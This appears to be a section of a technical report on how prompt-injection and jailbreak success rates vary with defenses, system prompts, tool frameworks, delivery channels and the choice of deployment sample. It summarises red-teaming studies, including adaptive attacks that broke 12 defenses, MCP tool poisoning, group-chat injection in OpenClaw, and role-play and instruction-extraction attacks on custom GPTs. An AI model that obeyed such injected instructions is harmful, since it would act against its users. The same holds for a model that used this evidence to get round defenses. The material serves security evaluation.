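Each attack is a repeated cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the text. A language model ran the search, either by mutating earlier attempts or by training on its own successes, depending on the defense. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same test.

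MELON is a defense that runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the defense therefore raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks succeeded even without it.

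Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They used each original paper's test where they could, so the 98% for RPO comes from requests for harmful content, while the figure for Data Sentinel is an accuracy at sorting texts into categories. The defenses also didn't all face the same attacks. An average of the 12 results would have no clear meaning, and PIGuard's 71% doesn't establish that it is the best defense of the 12.

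The experiment proves that, for each of the 12 defenses, low success rates on fixed attacks were not evidence of robustness. Because all 12 were broken and they span four kinds of defense, it is also unreasonable to trust the next near-zero rate measured on fixed attacks.

Nasr and colleagues had no complete list of defenses to sample from, and they chose their 12 for variety, so their experiment doesn't show what share of all defenses the same methods would break. If they had drawn the 12 at random from a complete list and broken all of them, they could have been 95% confident that the share was at least 78%. A share of defenses would still differ from a share of deployments, because a product that protects a million deployments and research code that protects none each count once among the 12.

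Later tests show why the missing list matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations, each meant to protect secrets, against an adaptive attacker. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but one that checked the model's output with ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Finding a known secret is easier than recognizing a harmful action, so this result may not carry over to email agents. Still, a list with many such filters would yield a much lower share of broken defenses.

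Another kind of defense checks an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking two examples, Progent and CaMeL, and says it is unknown whether such defenses can withstand a strong adaptive attacker.

How often adaptive attacks succeed is also less settled than whether they can break these defenses. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across a set of defenses from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model. The set included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, and the attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defenses that had looked strongest against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks succeeded against the same three defenses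 between 71% and 96% of the time. The two papers used different attackers and underlying models, so neither set of figures reflects the defenses alone.

### Whether an average means anything when attackers choose

One objection to any average is that attackers don't choose their targets at random. A burglar who knows which house has no lock will go to that house, so the average quality of the locks on the street doesn't predict whether he gets in. By the same reasoning, the 15% in the running example predicts only the success of an attacker who picks deployments at random.

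The objection is right that equal weights poorly forecast what a well-informed attacker will achieve, but the weakest deployment isn't necessarily a good forecast either. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, examines the traditional picture in which one defender faces one attacker who will try everything. This picture fits some targets but can't fit all of them. If the internet had two billion users and as many as two million attackers, there would still be a thousand users for every attacker, so most users couldn't have a persistent attacker of their own. The picture also makes it hard to explain why people who ignore most security advice aren't hacked every day.

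The article's explanation is cost. An attacker who wants money must find victims, break in and turn the access into cash, and the whole process has to be profitable on average. In a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. When an attack needs work on each victim, effort spent on the wrong victims can use up the profit. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest, and few features are that informative.

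According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), someone who attacks many people at once faces the sum of everybody's defensive effort instead of the weakest link. That is much closer to an average than to a maximum. A companion paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that someone who attacks victims one at a time has to concentrate on those of well above average value and ignore nearly everybody else. Such an attacker wants the most valuable deployments, which may not be the weakest.

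These arguments apply to attackers who want money. A government agency or a jealous former partner may keep trying however much money or effort it takes, and the traditional picture is about right for their victims.

The costs are also changing. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will let criminals attack widely and tailor each attack to its victim, when it used to be too expensive to do both at once. In one demonstration, they had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A model found over 600 passwords with more than 95% precision, while a conventional tool found slightly over 300 with just under 70%. The model's search cost between $60 and $100, and the conventional tool's cost $1.50.

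If they are right, fewer people can assume that attackers will ignore them, which strengthens the case for an average. An attacker who can easily tailor an attack to every deployment has little reason to choose among them, so the expected number of successes depends on P*, the average over deployments of the strongest attack's success rate on each. Easy tailoring raises the individual success rates and brings the weights closer to those of the population.

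Worst-case scores also give no credit to defenses that help partially on every input, as *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) explains for image classifiers. A classifier fails on a picture if any harmful change exists, however rare, so the score rewards only defenses that work perfectly on some pictures. In the running example, a defense that cut every deployment's success rate by nine tenths would lower the average from 15% to 1.5%, but the answer to "can any deployment fall?" would still be yes.

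An evaluator can report more than one number. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, considers both the easiest route of attack and the total exposure across all routes, because several middling routes can add up to a serious risk. Looking at both also helps predict what attackers will do after a repair. If the provider in the running example cut the success rate on email agents to 20%, an attacker looking for the weakest kind of deployment would move to document readers and succeed 30% of the time.

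### A chosen victim or a planted page

For prompt injections, the way the attack reaches its target often determines how much weight each deployment should get in the rate. Greshake and colleagues distinguish active injections, which the attacker sends to someone, for instance by email, from passive ones, which the attacker leaves in a public place for a system to retrieve. An attacker who sends an injection picks the victim and can tailor the text to the victim's assistant, while one who plants it on a web page reaches whichever agents visit the page.

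The average that matters for a planted injection is weighted by visits. Suppose an attacker in the running example hides an instruction in a public document. Plain chat never meets it. If document readers and email agents open the document in proportion to their use, readers account for two visits in three, and the success rate is

⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 80% = 47%.

This is a rate that neither the weakest deployment nor the average deployment would have predicted.

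A planted text also has to work on everyone with the same wording. Suppose half of the email agents fall only to one wording and half only to another. A sender who knows which agent a victim uses can break every one of them, but a page with a single wording can break at most half. In the notation above, the best that a single planted text can achieve is

maxₐ Σ wᵢpᵢ(a),

which can never exceed Σ wᵢ maxₐ pᵢ(a) for the same weights. A test that tailors its attacks to each target will therefore tend to overstate the danger from planted pages, even if it weights the targets correctly.

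Real planted injections look fairly generic. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages and server responses and confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which followed one of 54 templates. How often an agent would encounter one is a separate question. The agents that visit these pages are not a random sample of all agents, because many of the injections target a particular class of software. Some job candidates' pages contain instructions for hiring software, and injections on other pages target search engines, customer-support agents or programs that collect data.

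Khodayari and colleagues also tried the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structural markup, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how the visiting agent converts web pages, a design choice the attacker can't control in deployments they may know nothing about.

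### The worst case that a search finds

A search can only establish that the true worst case is at least as bad as what it found, so a reported worst case can be too low, even though people often present it as the cautious choice. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On a subset of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded on all of them. Anyone who had run only the automated search would have reported a worst case 31 percentage points too low.

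A year later the automated attackers were much stronger. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks carried over from a public red-teaming arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They then had 16 cooperating agents attack Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, trying to make it use a tool unrelated to the user's task. The defenses outside the model were switched off.

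| Model running the attack | Queries allowed | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |

An evaluator using the older attacker would have found no successful attacks. The rate was still rising steeply between 150 and 320 queries, so 34% is probably well below the rate a longer search would reach.

Letting the attackers learn made as much difference as giving them more queries. In another test by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting without any stored strategies. Within 150 queries, it broke 65% of scenarios when it could not save what had worked and 95% when it could.

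The search for the weakest deployment has the same problem. An evaluator who draws 20 deployments at random from the running example has a 36% chance of missing the email agents, and would then report a worst case of around 30% instead of 80%. If only one deployment in a thousand were weak, even 100 random draws would miss the weak ones nine times out of ten. Deliberately looking for weak deployments works better than drawing at random, but it can't establish that no weaker one exists.

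A reported maximum can also be too high when the evaluator makes few attempts per deployment. Suppose 50 deployments all have a true success rate of 10% and the evaluator attacks each one ten times. The highest observed rate will almost certainly be 30% or more, and about half the time it will be at least 40%, purely by chance. The evaluator can correct for this by attacking the apparent weakest deployment again and reporting the success rate from only the new attempts.

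An average has part of the same problem, because every pᵢ in it also comes from a search. If the evaluator didn't think of the stronger attacks that a real attacker would use, the average will be too low, even if random sampling accounts for the deployments that the evaluator didn't test.

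## How far the target's configuration moves the rate

Researchers have held the model and the attack fixed and changed only what surrounds the model. In some of these experiments, the attack success rate changed by more than 50 percentage points. Some configurations of a model can therefore be much easier to attack than others, so the weights in the population formula matter, and testing only the bare model is not enough.

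### One attack text, six system prompts

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used three established jailbreak methods to turn each of 50 harmful requests into an attack text against a model with no system prompt. They then sent the same texts to the same model under five system prompts, each describing a personality. The descriptions come from psychology research and have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

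The table gives the success rates for one of the methods, LAA, on seven open models.

| Model | No prompt | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
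| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

A system prompt about being organized and dutiful raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. Under another method, AutoDAN, the agreeable prompt lowered the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% with no system prompt to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one personality prompt gave a higher rate than no system prompt, even though the attacker had practiced on the model without one. Without a jailbreak, the requests failed under every prompt.

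With 50 requests per figure, one request is worth 2 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The big jump is real, since it also appeared on a larger set of 520 requests, where Llama 2 7B went from 1.5% with no prompt to 53.9% with the conscientious one. On two other sets of harmful requests, the same attack never succeeded against this model, whatever the system prompt. Park and colleagues used a cruder judge for those two sets, which looks for refusal phrases, but that judge gave 56% for the conscientious prompt on the original 50 requests, so the difference probably lies in the requests.

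Personality descriptions are an odd way to configure a product, so Park and colleagues also tested role prompts that people had shared online, such as "English Tutor". They drew 15 at random from the 51 suitable prompts in a public collection. The attack success rate on Llama 2 13B was 14% without a role prompt, and ranged from 4% with the performance engineer prompt to 64% with the philosophy tutor prompt. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 prompts raised the rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%.

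The 7B model is less safe than the 13B model under 13 of the 15 roles, and its attack success rate averages 52% across the roles, compared with 25% for the 13B model. With no system prompt, however, the 7B model looks safer, so someone who relied on those rates would choose the wrong model for most of these uses.

A prompt's effect could come from its meaning or its exact wording. To separate the two, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them all on Llama 2 13B. The five personalities kept their order, from an average of 47% for open to 18% for agreeable, and personality accounted for 74% of the variance in the rates. But rates for paraphrases of the same personality still had a standard deviation of about 5 to 8 points, and each personality's average was 6 to 17 points higher than the rate for its original prompt. The original agreeable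 prompt seemed to make the model safer, at 6% compared with 14% for no prompt, but its paraphrases averaged 18%, so testing one wording of each role can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

The prompts appear to shift the model's readiness to refuse. Park and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it started to respond and trained a simple classifier to tell attacks that would succeed from attacks that would fail. The classifier scores each response on a single scale, and a prompt's average score had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate. The researchers don't claim that a prompt's position on the scale causes attacks to succeed.

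The effect of the system prompt also depends on temperature. For LAA on Llama 2 7B, the gaps between system prompts were widest at temperature zero and narrowed as temperature rose, partly because the bare model's own rate climbed from 2% to 20%. For AutoDAN, the gaps widened as temperature rose. An evaluator who tests every system prompt at one temperature has still fixed a setting that deployers choose for themselves.

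All seven models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna are so easy to break with LAA that no system prompt makes much difference. System prompts may affect newer models less, or differently. Park and colleagues also call it an open question which prompts an evaluation should include to reflect real use. Even their random sample came from a list of prompts that people liked enough to share, rather than a list of deployments.

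### A hundred system prompts on one model

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried many more system prompts on a single small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. They picked it because its attack success rate was the closest to the median of 79 models they had tested. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 100 system prompts for it in six categories, including tone, role, output format and explicit safety rules. They tested each configuration with the same 2,622 prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%.

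With that many test prompts, chance accounts for only about 2 points either way. The main judge may account for more, because it counted any response of at least ten characters as a success unless the response contained one of 30 refusal phrases. A system prompt that only changed how the model worded its refusals could therefore have raised the measured rate.

The range shows how far a system prompt can move this model's attack success rate. The spread of the 100 rates depends on the system prompts o3-mini wrote and on the six categories, so it doesn't measure the spread among real deployments. If real developers include safety rules more or less often than o3-mini did, their deployments will have a different average rate.

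Helm and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an evaluator can skip most of this testing. Their method estimates the rate of a new configuration from a few test prompts, called probes, using configurations that the evaluator has already tested in full:

1. Send the same few probes to the new configuration and compare its responses with the stored responses of the others.
2. Convert each response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The distance between two configurations is the typical difference between their numbers over all the probes.
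3. Place the configurations on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible. The map has eight dimensions.
4. Predict the new configuration's rate from its position on the map and the known rates of the rest.
5. Combine this prediction with the direct result:

estimate = α × (share of probes that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map).

The weight α given to the direct result comes from configurations whose true rates are known. With few probes the direct result is very noisy, so the map should count for more. If the true rate is 50%, for example, five probes will usually give anything from 20% to 80%. In a parallel experiment across the 79 models, the average α was 17% with one probe and 84% with 50.

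To test this, Helm and colleagues tried to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of the configurations. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. The score was 0.62 with 5 probes, 0.73 with 10 and 0.86 with 50. Fifty probes are about 2% of a full test, so this way of deciding which configurations deserve a closer look takes little testing.

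The map is less helpful to an evaluator who has no stock of fully tested configurations to compare against, and the new configuration has to resemble some of them. The same author wrote all 100 prompts here, all of them ran on the same underlying model, and none of the systems had tools. A company's email agent might be far from anything on such a map.

### Where the attack comes in

Tools change the rate by giving attackers new ways to reach the model. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured this in *LivePI* using OpenClaw, a program that lets a model browse, run commands and handle messages. They installed it on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet, then ran 169 prompt injections with each of five models. The attackers' goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox and transferring money.

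| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial page (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

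The bottom row depends on how many cases each channel had. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 times, 15 of them in group chat. Without that channel, its rate would be 3 in 154, or 1.9%. With all five rows weighted equally, the rate would be 30%. The case counts reflect how many attack techniques suited each channel, so they don't measure how often an agent meets attacks there.

The order of the models also changes between email and local documents. GPT-5.3-Codex fails more than three times as often as GLM-5 on email, but GLM-5 fails more often on local documents, at 50% to 34%. With 50 cases in each cell, either gap could be partly chance, but a buyer should still be reluctant to rank the two models on their nearly identical totals.

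Attacks through group chat exploited a flaw in OpenClaw more than in the models. Zhao and colleagues inspected the program and found that it labels messages from anyone in a group as coming from the user, although it labels tool output separately. All five models therefore received a stranger's instruction as if their own user had typed it. The same models might have a much lower attack success rate in a program that labels group messages correctly.

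*ClawSafety* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw and in a similar program, Nanobot, and measured overall attack success rates of 40.0% and 48.6%. The gap is modest, but the most vulnerable channel changed. In OpenClaw, injections succeeded most often through skill files, which tell an agent how to do a task. In Nanobot, they succeeded most often through email, at 62.5% compared with 50.0% for skill files. A security team that used results from one program to decide what to harden first in the other would have chosen the wrong channel.

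The largest of these comparisons, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), tested 18 models, including more recent ones, in 12 frameworks, the software libraries that connect a model to its tools. The attacker controlled one tool and hid instructions in what it sent to the model, mostly in the tool's description. Across 45 scenarios, nine of the frameworks had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%. Each rate pools all 18 models, so the frameworks could still differ more for any one model.

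Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, won't load two tools with the same name, which blocks some of the attacks. AG2, at 4.6%, restricts what its tools can execute. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defense against this kind of attack in the code of any of the 12 frameworks.

The choice of model affected the attack success rate more than the choice of framework did. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%. Configuration can do little to raise Fable 5's rate against these attacks. But the scenarios were fixed in advance, and the browser agents that Chen and colleagues tested resisted fixed injections far better than revised ones.

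### Defenses that work on one task and fail on another

Developers usually advertise a defense with a rate from one or two benchmarks. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defenses against prompt injection on 13 tasks, using the same small model, Qwen3 4B, throughout. The table shows a few results for one fixed attack. The last column is the quality score of the model's summaries without an attack.

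| Defense | Success rate, questions on short passages | Success rate, summaries of long reports | Summary score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 89% | 0.24 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 83% | 0.24 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 72% | 0.24 |
| DataSentinel | 15% | 3% | 0.06 |
| PISanitizer | 1% | 3% | 0.24 |

PromptGuard stops every attack on short passages and hardly any on long reports. By attack success rate, DataSentinel is worse than PromptGuard on short passages and far better on long reports, at 3%, but it flags so many harmless reports that the summaries become nearly useless. Another detector, Attention Tracker, cut the success rate to zero on almost every task, but the average quality score without attack fell from 0.74 to 0.15. The attack success rate of a defended system is hard to judge without a measure of how well the system still does its job.

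PISanitizer, which removes suspicious instructions from the text, does well in both columns. On agents, it cut the success rate from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo but made little difference on WASP, a set of attacks on web agents, where the rate was 37% without it and 38% with it. An adaptive attack against it succeeded 86% of the time on average over the 13 tasks.

Geng and colleagues report attack success rates averaged over 13 tasks, such as 25% for PromptGuard under the fixed attack. That average describes a deployment that divides its work equally among the tasks, which include code completion and finding a passage in a long text, and few deployments do this. A company that only summarizes long reports should expect a rate near 83%.

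How many attacks a detector catches also depends on the harmless inputs it receives. A detector gives each input a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, which its owner usually sets according to how many false alarms users will tolerate. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors on several test sets at fixed false-alarm rates. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, performed well on ordinary prompt injections. But on a harder subset, where the harmless inputs contained words typical of attacks, it caught only 0.3% of the attacks with 5% false alarms allowed. A much simpler method based on word frequencies had the best overall score on that subset. The scanner would presumably protect a security firm, whose staff often write about attacks, less well than a business whose staff rarely do.

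Sometimes the defense is a sentence or two in the system prompt. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) added the same safety prompt to 13 models that use tools and found no consistent benefit. The largest reduction in the overall attack success rate was 9 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the prompt helped against only a fifth of the attack types.

Instructions made more difference in a study of email agents that decide whether to open a link. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models under 10 system prompts on 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing. The phishing emails were written to fool people, so they contain no hidden instructions for the model. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of them when its system prompt prioritized security and 97% when the prompt emphasized efficiency.

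The same instruction also affected models differently. One rule, which let the agent override a sign that an email was safe, raised the false-alarm rate by 2.6 points on one model and by 65 on another. Litvak got the best detection by telling agents to check whether the sender's domain matched the link. Attackers can arrange a match by registering one domain for both. Against this tactic, agents with these prompts missed up to half of the phishing they had previously caught. Nearly all the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains, so the false-alarm rate would also be higher in an inbox where colleagues share links to other sites.

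A defense can look perfect when it closely matches the attacks used to test it. Zhao and colleagues added a filter and a set of tool-use rules to OpenClaw, and the attack success rate with GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. They had written seven of the rules for the wallet, mailbox and other resources that their attacks targeted, and they do not claim that the result carries over to other attacks.

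### Why one correction factor fails

An evaluator who has tested only bare models might hope to adjust the results afterward, by measuring how much a certain system prompt changes the rate on one model and applying the same change to the rest. This works only if the prompt affects every model in the same way. Statisticians divide a table of rates into parts to check:

rate = overall average + model effect + configuration effect + interaction.

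The model and configuration effects are called main effects. The main effect of a system prompt is the average change it makes across all the models, and the interaction is the part of a particular model's rate under that prompt that the two main effects don't explain. The group-chat flaw in OpenClaw behaves like a main effect, since it exposed all five models alike.

The conscientious prompt in the LAA table had a very different effect. Compared with no prompt, it changed the seven models' rates by +56, 0, −12, −4, −2, −6 and −2 points. The average change of +4 points describes none of the models. It greatly understates the increase for Llama 2 7B and has the wrong sign for five others.

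A correction taken from a single model does no better. Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while Llama 2 13B stayed at its bare rate of 14%. Multiplying the 13B model's bare rate by the 7B model's factor of 29 would predict 406%, which is impossible. Adding the 7B model's 56 points would predict 70%. Applying the 7B model's change in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) avoids impossible answers, but would predict 92%.

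Some interactions between prompt and model appear only because the rates are compared in percentage points. Vicuna starts at 96%, so no prompt could add 56 points to its rate, and converting the rates to odds removes that kind of problem. No conversion helps when a prompt raises one model's rate and lowers another's. The extraverted prompt raised Llama 2 7B's attack success rate from 2% to 16% and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 90% to 38%, so no single factor fits both.

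How well an attack works also depends on the model. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weak model may not understand the disguise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a capability threshold below which a model responds harmlessly because it is confused, and above which the attack works unless safety training covered that disguise. *SoK* (2025), a review of 272 studies, also warns that a low success rate can reflect this kind of failure to understand. Replacing a deployment's model with a more capable one could therefore make some attacks more successful.

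Recent frontier models differ in which attacks they resist, though attacks on them succeed at much lower rates. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive message succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the rate for a full search for a better prompt. The same approach succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5.

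Interactions increase the number of tests needed. Suppose a model's users choose among 20 system prompts, 5 sets of tools and 4 defenses, which gives 400 configurations. If there were only main effects, 27 tests would be enough to work out all 400 rates, with one test for the baseline and one for each alternative. If all three choices can interact, no rate can be worked out from the others, so all 400 configurations need testing.

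They also change what an evaluator has to know about the population. Suppose half of all deployments can read email, half have a filter, and the success rates are as follows (the figures are invented).

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No email access | 10% | 5% |
| Email access | 50% | 10% |

The population rate is 10% if the deployments with email access are exactly the ones with a filter, and 27.5% if the filters are all on the other deployments. Without an interaction between filters and email access, a filter would remove 5 points everywhere, email agents with a filter would have a 45% attack success rate, and the population rate would be 27.5% in both cases. The evaluator would then need to know only how common filters and email access are separately. Because of the interaction, the evaluator has to know which deployments have both.

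## Finding a list of deployments to draw from

An evaluator needs a list of deployments to count how many combine email access with a filter, or to draw deployments at random. No complete list exists. The possible sources each cover a different part of the population: public chatbot stores, registries of tools and skills for agents, scans of the internet, collections of system prompts, and the logs of the companies that run the models.

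### How a faulty list changes the rate

Undercoverage means a sampling frame leaves out part of the target population. Overcoverage means it includes entries that don't belong, such as abandoned projects. Duplicates give one deployment several chances of being drawn.

Suppose the population in the running example has 1,000 deployments: 700 plain chats, 250 document readers and 50 email agents. A public directory lists 400 of the chats, 100 of the document readers (three times each) and 10 of the email agents. It also has 90 abandoned entries, where every attack fails because nothing responds. An evaluator attacks every entry once.

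| What the evaluator attacks | Entries | Expected successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| The listed deployments, once each | 510 | 58 | 11% |
| The same, plus the abandoned entries | 600 | 58 | 10% |
| The directory as it stands, with duplicates | 800 | 118 | 15% |

The estimate from the uncleaned directory is almost exactly right, but only because the duplicates happen to cancel the other two errors. Removing the duplicates and the abandoned entries moves the estimate further from the truth, to 11%. Cleaning a list fixes overcoverage and duplicates, but it can't add the 40 email agents that were never listed.

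Internet researchers had the same problem with lists of popular websites, which they often use to represent the whole web. *A Long Way to the Top* (Scheitle, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2018) repeated several published measurements with different lists and on different dates. Results were generally higher for popular sites than for websites at large, often by a factor of ten, and some lists changed so much from day to day that the results were unstable. *Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2019) showed that outsiders could also manipulate the rankings, in one case with a single web request. It introduced a combined list, averaged over 30 days, that researchers can cite by version. Evaluators of AI deployments should likewise name the list they use, give its date and keep a copy.

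### Public stores of custom chatbots

The best-known store is OpenAI's GPT Store. Each entry is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its builder's own instructions, files and connections to outside services. This is close to what this report means by a deployment. The store doesn't include custom GPTs that their builders kept private, or anything built on other platforms.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, started from a crawl that had found 349,000 custom GPTs by March 2024. They drew about 5% at random, or 16,717, of which 1,813 were no longer available, and ran seven types of attack on the rest with prepared prompts. A role-play jailbreak worked on 96.5% of the GPTs and a request for the hidden instructions on 92.9%, but a prompt telling the chatbot to ignore all its rules worked on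 only about 6%.

These percentages underrepresent GPTs in the two catch-all categories, "None" and "Other". The random sample contained 14,904 available GPTs, but the analysis kept only 200 from each of these categories, so the published counts add up to about 4,650. The two categories appear to make up about 71% of the sample but only 9% of the results. This makes little difference for most of the attacks. The exception is writing a message to trick someone out of their password, which 55% of the GPTs in these categories did, compared with 82% of the others. Weighting each category by its share of the sample would lower the reported 80% to about 63%, if the GPTs that were kept are typical of their categories.

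The evaluator runs such tests through an ordinary account, so OpenAI's terms of use determine what is allowed. If a custom GPT connects to its builder's server, an attack can also reach that server, which belongs to neither OpenAI nor the evaluator.

This list will soon disappear because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all plans. The standard date for Enterprise customers is December 11, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the successor as "an evolution of GPTs". Teams share these agents within their own organization, so a crawler can't see them.

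### Registries of tools and skills

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. Programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers. Developers publish them in public registries and marketplaces, along with skills, which can include instructions for an agent and scripts.

A registry lists components, and each component may be part of thousands of deployments or none. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 755 of the 62,219 skills on Skills.sh, one of the larger skill marketplaces, had more than 1,000 installations. An evaluator who draws skills at random will therefore mostly test ones that few people use.

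The lists overlap, and many of their entries are invalid or out of date. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces. Only about half remained after they removed placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and projects without working code. Of the projects, 41.9% appeared in more than one marketplace but only 6.9% in four or more. Using one marketplace therefore misses many servers, and merging several creates duplicates. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub, and about a fifth were duplicates. Another 21,800 skills were still listed but were no longer in the projects that had held them.

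A list can also look safer after entries are deleted. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 7,353 of the 42,447 skills they had collected were already gone. Platforms and users tend to remove malicious skills, so the remaining skills probably include fewer malicious ones than people had been able to install.

Even the official registry gives an incomplete view. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026 but could get source code for only 14,353. Most of the others had no usable link to their code, or the link no longer worked. Kraishan left these servers out of the calculations instead of counting them as safe.

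The legal position is simplest for code that people download and run themselves. An evaluator can install a copy on a separate machine and attack it, subject to the software license. But some entries point to a server on somebody else's machine, and attacking it raises the same legal questions as attacking a server found by a scan.

### Scans of the internet

A scanner can contact every public address on the internet and record which ones respond like a certain program. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, did this daily for a year to find Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Each entry in their list is an address that answered, and they found 16,059 on the last day and 152,137 over the whole year.

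A list of addresses collected over a year differs greatly from one collected on a single day. Addresses that appeared on only one day make up 26.4% of the year's list, but less than 1% of the addresses that respond on an average day. The largest cloud companies hosted at least 27% of these addresses, but only 5% of those seen on more than 180 days. Someone who drew from the year's list would mostly pick servers that were gone by the time of the test.

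Addresses also don't match deployments one to one. A server that changes its address can appear twice, and one address can offer several models. The scan misses servers behind a firewall or a login, servers on the newer IPv6 addresses, and any that don't use Ollama's usual port. It therefore finds deployments that their owners left open, and those owners may have been careless in other ways too.

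The count can change enormously with the definition and the date. For OpenClaw, the agent program used in several of the earlier experiments, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found just over 900 installations exposed without a login. Holzbauer and colleagues cite 55,561 installations visible to the search engine Shodan around March 2026. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 reachable from the internet later that month, including over 15,000 that were directly exploitable.

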